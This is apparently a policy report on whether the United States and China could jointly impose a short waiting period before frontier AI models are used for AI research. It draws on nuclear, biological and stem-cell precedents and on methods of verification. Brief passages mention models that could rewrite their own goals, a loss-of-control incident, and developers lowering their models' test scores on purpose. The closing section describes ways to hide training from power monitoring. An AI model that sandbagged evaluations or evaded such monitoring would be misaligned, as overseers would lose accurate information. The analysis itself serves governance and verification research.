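On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. These cells can grow into any tissue of the body, and scientists destroy an embryo to obtain them. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin had isolated the first human lines in 1998, so the United States was limiting its own research in a field it had started and led. Companies, foundations and states could still pay for work on new lines.

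*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to follow the research that built on the field's early discoveries. It estimated that American output fell 35% to 40% below what it would otherwise have been. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Researchers at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners then led a recovery. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, and President Obama lifted the federal limit in 2009.

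Hardly any countries followed the American example of restricting embryonic stem-cell research. Germany adopted a cut-off date for imported cell lines in 2002, but its own long-standing law on embryos explains this better than American influence does. Britain, Israel and Singapore continued the research and supported it. Some work also moved abroad. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist, left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001.

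South Korea seemed to have taken the lead when Hwang Woo-suk announced in 2004 and 2005 that he had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that he had fabricated the results. He had also used eggs from junior members of his team. This was a single scandal, but it is the kind people fear when they warn that work will move to less careful places.

The study doesn't give a leakage rate for AI or even for stem cells, because a shortfall in American papers doesn't show how much of the missing work researchers in other countries did instead. It does show that researchers look for options a rule still allows. Bush restricted one source of funding, and scientists at rich universities found others within about two years. Researchers would respond the same way to a waiting period that covered only some sites or companies.

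A donor could replace a federal grant for a stem-cell laboratory, but hardly anyone outside the largest companies could replace a frontier training campus. Stem-cell scientists also published their findings, so Americans could read what foreigners discovered during the restriction, whereas a foreign AI company that moved ahead could keep its methods secret.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The main rivals followed one another into a nuclear test moratorium that lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing, just after finishing a large series of tests. The United States and Britain were about to begin their own series and went ahead with them.

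That summer, Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of stations could detect tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. All three countries hurried through tests in the weeks before that date. The Soviet Union carried out its last on 3 November, and all three then stopped without a treaty or inspections.

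France had not joined the moratorium on nuclear tests and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. It had been planning the bomb for years, so this was not work that had moved there from the countries that stopped testing. By then Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States began underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed but was not ready for a major series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy said the country should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

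Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, draws a different lesson from the period. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments, and that China's leaders have never had such an experience. The dates partly support him. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a treaty against most nuclear tests within ten months of the crisis. But they had stopped testing four years before it, so rivals can hold back together without first coming close to disaster, although these two had difficulty keeping the pause going.

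After the crisis, another first move had more success. Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and the three powers signed the treaty in August. The treaty allowed underground tests, so weapons development continued. France and China refused to sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

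A joint waiting period for AI could end as suddenly as the nuclear test moratorium did. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, warns that the compute built up in the meantime would make a renewed race more dangerous. Something similar happened in 1961, when months of preparation let the Soviet Union carry out a burst of tests that the United States could not immediately match.

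Nuclear tests were easier to detect than a company's internal use of an AI model. Seismographs and air samples could reveal a large explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a company can use a new model for research without producing anything visible from outside.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, and he asked for nothing in return. His advisers thought that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Cheap biological weapons would also have helped weaker countries more than the United States.

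Nixon backed a British proposal for a treaty, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that chemical weapons be banned together with biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Most countries have since joined, though few of them had a biological weapons programme to give up.

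The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that South Africa and Iraq also had secret programmes. It argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but not sign anything that limits American companies.

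The Soviet programme supports that warning about unverified promises, but it is weaker evidence that American restraint was a mistake. The Soviet Union had made biological weapons long before 1969, so it was continuing its own work rather than taking over America's. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were Soviet citizens.

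Distrust may explain part of the Soviet decision. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's main civilian organisation, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme too. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret work. If so, the United States had held back but failed to convince its rival that it had, and in a stag hunt each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. Other Soviet officials may have wanted weapons that their enemy had given up.

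Frontier AI resembles biological research in that the same work can serve civilian and harmful purposes. Large data centres are much harder to hide than laboratories, although research with a finished model needs far fewer machines than training it. The biggest difference is that Nixon renounced biological weapons his advisers thought he could do without, while many American officials think AI will decide which country is strongest.

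### How China has responded

Chinese officials have criticised American calls to slow down without saying whether China would wait if the United States did. On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei's first essay on pacing, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development. Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that he did not directly address the proposals to slow down.

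When Guo complained about fear-mongering, he may have been responding as much to Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security as to the slowdown. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the journalist's question mentioned both.

Other parts of the government have criticized American motives more harshly. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The commerce ministry said the United States wanted to monopolize the industry, though it was responding to accusations about distillation, not to the proposed slowdown.

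The same government says that AI could escape control. In June, Premier Li Qiang warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control. These statements suggest that China's leaders take one premise of the stag hunt seriously, but neither man proposed slowing down.

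A post by the state broadcaster CCTV comes closest to setting terms. According to the Center for American Progress, observers widely read it as China's conditions for talks in September. CCTV called for the two sides to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. It also said that the United States must first show that any rules work on its own companies, and asked why Washington shouldn't investigate Anthropic and subject it to outside audits before asking China to restrict Chinese models.

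Chinese state newspapers made the fullest accusations of containment. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to Forbes BiH, the paper said he wanted to choke China's development, widen the technological gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. China Daily said the American companies were trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the China Daily article also supported safety talks and said the two countries should cooperate on risks neither could manage alone.

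The accusation of containment has some basis, since Amodei's plan includes chip controls. But he also wants a slowdown to bind American companies first, which suggests that containment isn't his only aim.

Individual experts have gone further than the ministries. Qi quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that no company will really slow down and that each wants the others to. Zhou Mi, of a research academy under the commerce ministry, blamed American zero-sum thinking and called for coordination among major economies. The government doesn't necessarily share the opinions its newspapers quote, although the papers choose whom to quote.

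The most informative expert views came from a forum in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper relaying a report from the South China Morning Post, quotes Gao Wen saying "development is paramount". Gao directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He rejected a general slowdown but said restrictions should target systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. His position leaves room for some limits on recursive self-improvement, which can produce such systems.

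Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. He urged mandatory incident reporting and wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report to the other.

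Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. That is one of the better arguments for a fixed waiting period, because a company has to wait even if its tests have found no problems. The newspaper doesn't report Xue making this argument.

### Would an early pause signal seriousness or waste leverage?

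The AI Futures Project wants the United States to move first. Lifland writes that the country should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

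This plan is designed for a rival in a stag hunt. Ma's complaint that companies only want others to slow down would be hard to maintain if the leading American laboratories had visibly stopped their research. A pause required by law would also be more convincing than the companies' voluntary pauses in 2026.

Showing China the reasons for a pause might help as much as the pause itself. Helen Toner says in the Center for American Progress report that the United States can influence China by honestly showing what it observes and what it is doing in response. She considers the Hugging Face attack the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control might look like. The report recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the technical details of the attack.

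McGuire, who wrote before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 and was not replying to Lifland, would do almost the opposite. He thinks China will not accept serious limits while it believes it can catch up. He says that the Americans sent technical experts to the official AI talks in 2024, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He wants to close the gaps in those controls, widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and then negotiate. He expects that if China were falling far behind, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI and agree to limits of its own.

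On this view, an early pause gives up some of the United States' lead before it has received anything in return. It might also leave the two countries closer together at the most dangerous stage, when each would have less time to spare for safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that a premature or badly run slowdown can use up both the lead and the political will for a later slowdown. Its author still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

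McGuire's plan has problems too. He says an agreement would be impossible to verify at present, but expects China to keep one later because it would fear that superior American models could detect cheating. That assumes better AI will make verification possible. Widening the lead also takes time, and if AI could speed up its own development as quickly as the AI Futures Project fears, the dangerous period might be over before the United States gained the extra months.

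Pressure may also fail. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an article in the University of California, San Diego publication China Focus, argues that economic pain cannot force a state to give up an interest it considers existential. Pressure works only if the concession is small enough for the target to accept, and it stops working once the target can buy the same goods elsewhere. China cannot yet replace American chips at scale, which supports McGuire's position for now. But if Beijing comes to see AI as essential to its survival, tighter controls could make it more determined to catch up.

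Some advocates of a pause would therefore give up leverage to gain trust. alesziegler, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours easing chip controls if superintelligence may be near, because he thinks an immediate international pause is then the priority. Easing them would be a much riskier signal than waiting, because a country can restart its research if others don't follow, but it can't take back chips it has already sold.

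The United States would keep some bargaining power during Lifland's pause, because it could still threaten to resume development while it was ahead. That threat would weaken with each month of a full halt. Lifland's argument is therefore strongest for a pause with an early deadline for progress in talks, and McGuire's is strongest against a pause that continues with no reply from China. A 60-to-90-day wait before research use would risk less than a halt, but it would be a weaker signal because companies would keep training and selling models throughout.

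The United States could take the first step that the CCTV post asked for and lose hardly any of its lead. Washington could impose audits and incident reporting on its own companies by law, which Amodei and Gong both want in some form, and China could no longer say that the rules were meant only for others. Before the United States gave up months of development, this step would test whether Beijing meant the condition, though it wouldn't prove that China would accept a waiting period.

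But the United States has already begun to apply pressure. Its November controls on remote access to chips came before any American waiting period, so China would probably see a wait in 2027 as part of the same policy. American negotiators would have to explain which they were prepared to change, the chip controls or the waiting period, if China also waited.

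## How could countries wait together?

A country can use its own law to start bringing others into a waiting period before anyone signs a treaty. The law can make the length of the wait depend on what rivals do, or give foreign companies and governments a reason to adopt the same rule. An agreement between the United States and China would go further. Several groups have drafted one, but most drafts describe a pause or a cap lasting a decade or more, not a wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model.

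### National rules that could draw others in

Congress could pass a waiting period that shortens or lapses if rivals don't match it. For example, American companies might have to wait 90 days at first, but only 30 days or none if China still had no comparable rule a year later. This would limit how long China could race while the United States waited. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gets 4 if it races while its rival waits, 3 if both wait and 2 if both race. Suppose this trial period takes up a share *s* of the time that matters, and the American wait lapses afterward if China hasn't matched it. China gets 4*s* + 2(1 − *s*) by racing throughout and 3 by matching from the start, so it does better to match if *s* is less than one-half. A short trial could therefore persuade even a government that would most like to race while its rival waits to adopt a matching rule.

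This assumes that the United States can tell whether China has matched the wait. If it can't, China does best by announcing a wait and secretly racing. The law would also have to say what happens when there is doubt. If the wait lasts until officials prove that China is cheating, American companies may wait for months while their rivals don't. If it lapses unless officials certify that China is complying, any doubt ends it, and companies that dislike the wait have a reason to create doubt.

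A market-access rule would bar the sale of any model whose developer had not waited, wherever it was trained. American customers couldn't replace a delayed American model with a foreign one that had skipped the wait, and foreign companies that wanted those customers would have to wait too. A similar American law, passed in 1989, bans imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm sea turtles, unless the exporting country protects turtles about as well as American law does. Several exporting countries then required fishermen to fit their nets with escape hatches for turtles. The World Trade Organization ruled in 1998 that the United States had applied the law unfairly but accepted a revised version in 2001.

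Chinese AI developers probably have less to lose from a sales ban than the shrimp exporters did. Many American businesses use their open-weight models without paying them anything, and a ban could hardly stop a firm from downloading one. It also wouldn't limit research in China. The rule would work better on a Canadian or French company that depended on American customers, or on an American laboratory that was thinking of leaving.

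Chip exports give the United States more leverage over other governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would certify the rules. Those rules could include a waiting period. Belfield points out that AI chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Each of the nuclear suppliers' dual-use goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

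This condition would work best on countries that might host relocated training, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. It would work less well on China because the United States already refuses to sell China its best chips, so it can't threaten to withhold them. The United States would have to offer China more chips in return for waiting, which would reverse current policy. Belfield also assumes that frontier models will keep needing more compute. He concedes that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed that.

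A 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the construction of new AI data centres until the country had national safeguards, and would bar exports of AI chips to countries without similar safeguards. The export ban addresses the objection that companies would build the data centres abroad instead. But a halt to construction isn't a waiting period, since companies could still train a new model in their existing data centres and use it for research as soon as it was trained.

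### Four proposals for a long pause

Treaty drafts go back at least to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) applied principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. Four later proposals show how different a joint pause could look:

- Plan A is the scenario that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends to the American and Chinese governments.
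- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide the text of a treaty, article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone.
- The "hardwired pause", which three Berkeley professors describe in Mint, would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
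- The compute "pause button" comes from Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of them belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

| Proposal | Parties | What triggers it | What it restricts | Length | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The United States and China, then other countries | A deal between the two governments in the late 2020s | All new training at first, then models above a shared ceiling | About a decade | The governments raise the ceiling as safety research advances |
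| Draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to all | The treaty's entry into force | Large training runs and research into better methods | Possibly decades | Researchers show over several years that they can control such systems |
| Hardwired pause | The United States, China and countries that supply chipmakers | An agreement to stop making training chips | Chip production | A decade or more | Cheaper training eventually makes it hard to sustain |
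| Pause button | All countries | A training run that would exceed a compute threshold | Access to the chips such a run needs | Temporary, with no fixed length | Regulators can revise the threshold |

These are all long pauses or caps rather than recurring waits like Amodei's. Plan A comes closest, because the two governments would let AI advance in steps.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan that begins with each country declaring its compute, a temporary worldwide stop to new training runs, and negotiations between governments. In the next stage, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), existing companies would train stronger models from the early 2030s in data centres that both countries could inspect, and both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the most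 brilliant people and use those models to work on AI safety until about 2040. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote some of the plan's text but isn't an official author.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. He argues that agreements between rivals seldom last, citing New START, the Russian-American nuclear treaty that expired in 2026. A country that hid a small share of its chips might build something dangerous with them after a decade or so. Training also gets cheaper each year, so the rules become harder to enforce.

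The plan's critics worry about what happens if the deal breaks down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan pauses improvements in software but lets the world keep building data centres. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so companies that abandoned the deal at the end could race with 10,000 times as much compute. A short wait creates much less of this danger, because compute would grow by only about a third in 90 days if it kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year.

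*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would see what every data centre is doing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. The two governments would have to agree each time before raising the ceiling, and either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

Scher and colleagues define much more of their plan with fixed numbers. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would cover models well below today's frontier. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, at a monitored site.

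The treaty would also restrict research, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the treaty's compute limit could produce a model that would take about 240 times as much compute to train today. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but don't see how a cap could last without those restrictions.

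Scher and colleagues also insist on including every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign this, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

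The hardwired pause depends on a bottleneck in the chip industry. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it gets its mirrors from a single German firm. Governments could use this bottleneck to make factories switch to chips that run approved models well but can't practically train new ones. Some designs would build a model's weights permanently into the chip. As the new chips became plentiful, governments would retire the old ones. Scientists could still use training chips for declared projects in internationally run research centres.

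The Berkeley professors concede that a pause might fail if countries didn't first count the chips that already exist. It could also turn the makers of approved models into monopolists. Because chipmakers would have to redesign their products, the approach makes sense only for a very long pause.

The hardwired pause also restricts almost the opposite of what Amodei wants to restrict. It stops new training but lets people run approved models for any purpose, including AI research. People could therefore spend ten years using approved models to design better training methods, which anyone with enough old chips could then use.

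### What would a matched wait of 60 to 90 days need?

A short wait would not require new chips or a ban on large training runs. But the United States and China would have to settle three issues that the proposals for long pauses can partly avoid.

Countries would first need to agree on which models are capable enough to trigger the wait. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to measure compute, because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of and a regulator can apply a compute limit before training starts. They would use broad capability tests only to update the limit, lowering it when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This approach suits a ban on training better than a wait before research use, because a developer can also improve a finished model with relatively little further training. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for such training, at a tenth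 of the limit for new models.

For a short wait, the two governments would probably have to agree on a set of tests. The governments could add up improvements since the last model that triggered a wait, so that developers couldn't avoid the rule by advancing in small steps. If the trigger were ten points on an agreed scale and a company improved its models by four points at a time, every third model would trigger a wait. Each government would also want assurance that the other's companies hadn't deliberately lowered their models' scores to stay below the trigger.

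The choice of baseline matters even more between countries than between American companies, because a Chinese developer several months behind would never have to wait if the rule compared its models with the best in the world.

Both sides would also have to know when the wait began. Registering the model with both governments would be a clearer start than the end of training, which outsiders can't see. A company could resume training whenever it liked, or claim that training had ended two months earlier and that most of the wait was already over. If companies couldn't use an unregistered model for research, they would want to register early, since each day's delay would postpone that use. Inspectors would still have to look for secret use of unregistered models.

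Finally, developers finish their models at different times, so each country would worry about having to wait first. Suppose an American company registers a model on 1 March and waits until 30 May, and a Chinese company is due to register one on 1 June. If China leaves the agreement on 31 May, it will have benefited from the American wait without waiting itself.

A common calendar could reduce this problem. New models might become available for research only on the first day of each quarter, and only if their developers had registered them at least 60 days earlier. Both countries would give up something every quarter, and inspectors would know which dates to watch. But the wait would vary from 60 days to about five months, depending on when a company finished. Companies would plan their training around the deadlines, as they already do for product launches.

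### Are equal waits fair to the country that is behind?

A country that is ahead stays ahead if everyone waits equally long. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and keeps pace entirely through its own work. If a joint rule halves both countries' speed, China needs 12 months to reach the present American level. Beijing would see agreeing to the rule as promising to stay in second place for longer.

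Copying makes an equal wait more favorable to China. In the round-number version of Li Gan's equation, the leader advances one unit a month. A follower six units behind also advances one unit, 0.2 through its own research and 0.8 through diffusion. If the rule halved the leader's speed and the follower's own research but left diffusion alone, the gap would shrink from six units to three over time. China would still be six months behind, because three units take six months at half speed, but its models would be closer to the American ones in capability. China would lose this advantage if American companies blocked most copying during the wait, so an American negotiator who offered equal waits and promised tougher action against distillation would be offering much less than it seemed.

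A cap has the opposite effect, because once both countries reach it, neither can pull ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. Alexander thinks China might accept Plan A because it is currently losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a deal would be very hard to make. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment backed by inspections. Friedman adds that even if both countries feared losing control of AI, they would still have to agree on who inspects military sites, who sets the thresholds and who gets the gains afterwards.

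That is a strong argument against assuming that countries facing the same danger will adopt the same policy. It is a weaker argument against a short wait, which would leave the American lead roughly as it is. China might prefer a short wait to racing if it expects, as Epoch AI does, that the lead will grow once AI speeds up AI research. A rule against using new models for research would then hold back the United States more than China, even if both waited for the same number of days.

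The two countries could also agree to wait for different lengths of time, but one naval precedent is discouraging. In 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Terms that favour the country that is behind might last longer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years, and richer countries later paid into a fund to help them. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined, partly because industry soon found substitutes for the chemicals.

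Shared safety research would be the easiest compensation for the United States to offer. In Gan's simulation, much of the global danger comes from a follower that learns about safety half as fast as the leader, so better safety work in China would protect Americans too. But research into how models work can also help a company make them stronger. The Chinese government also may not value safety research much if its goal is to catch up.

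Chips would be worth more to China. Anthropic calls them the most important ingredient in developing AI and credits export controls with holding China back. On that view, selling China advanced chips in return for a wait would reduce the lead more than the wait itself would. Chips that can only run already trained models would be a smaller concession, because China could serve customers without gaining much ability to train new ones. But a new model can do AI research on such chips, the use Amodei's wait is meant to delay. Chips with an approved model built into them would carry less risk, though a developer wouldn't want many while new models appear every few months.

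Plan A would encourage smaller countries to join by offering them data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Belfield's proposed international agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI as well as check compliance. A wait of 60 to 90 days would probably not need such large incentives, since few countries outside the United States and China have a developer that it would delay.

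### Where the official talks stand

Trump and Xi announced an AI safety channel after they met in Washington in September 2026. The two governments planned a regular dialogue on AI risks and a direct line for warning each other about serious incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

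On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He didn't propose that either country slow down. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

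Xi and Trump met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

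The most specific result concerned the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This is broader than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's wording, as Rediff reports it, mentions security risks and human control but not military decisions, so the two governments may describe the agreement differently.

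BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with the reports of no breakthrough, and the article doesn't say what the guardrails would be.

It isn't clear whether the new dialogue has begun. The Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI during the APEC summit, and that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel is uncertain. The American chip rule of 16 November had just worsened relations, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

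Unofficial talks have lasted longer. The Brookings Institution and CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have held 14 rounds of discussions on AI since October 2019 and published three reports on AI terminology. A matched wait would require the two governments to mean the same thing by a "training run" and a "new model", and this work has given their experts some practice in agreeing on terms.

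Governments can prepare for an agreement before they settle who gains from it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends faster work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other can make a deal. It also recommends extending the American lead to buy time and increase American leverage. A larger lead might make China more willing to negotiate, as Chris McGuire expects, but it would also make waiting periods of equal length less attractive to Beijing.

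The incident channel could support a narrower promise than waiting after every advance. If either country reported a serious loss of control, both could keep their newest models out of AI research for 60 days. The alert would give them a common start date, and they would need to agree only on what counts as a serious incident, which Gong Ke has already urged them to define. But each country would have a reason not to report its own accidents, because a report would restrict its own research as well as its rival's.

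## Could a shared waiting period be checked?

A country could more easily check whether its rival was keeping a shared waiting period if the wait came before release rather than before training. A wait before release needs little inspection, because anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale. Training is less visible, but a large run occupies thousands of chips for months and draws a lot of power, so it leaves traces that outsiders can look for.

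Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company was keeping to a wait before research use, the kind Amodei proposes. The company may already be running the same model in the same building for customers and for exempt safety work. From outside, a model answering customers' questions looks much like one designing its successor. An inspector would need people or instruments inside the company to learn which model ran, on which machines and for what purpose.

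### What each method can detect

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared computing is what its owner claims, and that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. The paper concludes that governments could eventually do both in several largely independent ways, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so its methods suit training runs better than research that takes a few weeks.

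The table combines its findings with those of later reviews.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Many existing chips have no publicly known location | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones |
| Site inspections and power meters | Undeclared training at a known site | Little information about how people use a finished model | Inspections have precedents, but meters need real-world tests |
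| Audited training records | False claims about how a company trained a model | Missing entries | Keeping records is easy, but proving them complete is not |
| Embedded evaluators | Forbidden use of a new model | Evaluators can overlook or misjudge a project | Already working at Anthropic |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | What each chip has been doing | Both sides must trust the chip | Needs years of research |
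| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any kind | Few people may know about them | Ready now |

### Counting chips and finding hidden sites

New chips are the easiest to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

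Satellites can find large data centres. One with about 10,000 H100s uses around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One researcher's software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is hiding data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

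A wait before pretraining could work even if some chips stayed hidden, because the largest known sites have the computing power of several hundred thousand H100s or more. Research needs much less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger site. But a company that broke a 90-day wait could run the small experiments in secret, then legally test the best ideas in its main data centre on day 91.

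### Watching the power supply

Inspectors who know where a data centre is could check for training without entering it. In most large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this rhythm with a meter on the building's power supply, even when the rhythm drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had falsely declared as ordinary use of a finished model, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

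The researchers then tried eight ways to hide the training. The only one that worked well was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model with this method.

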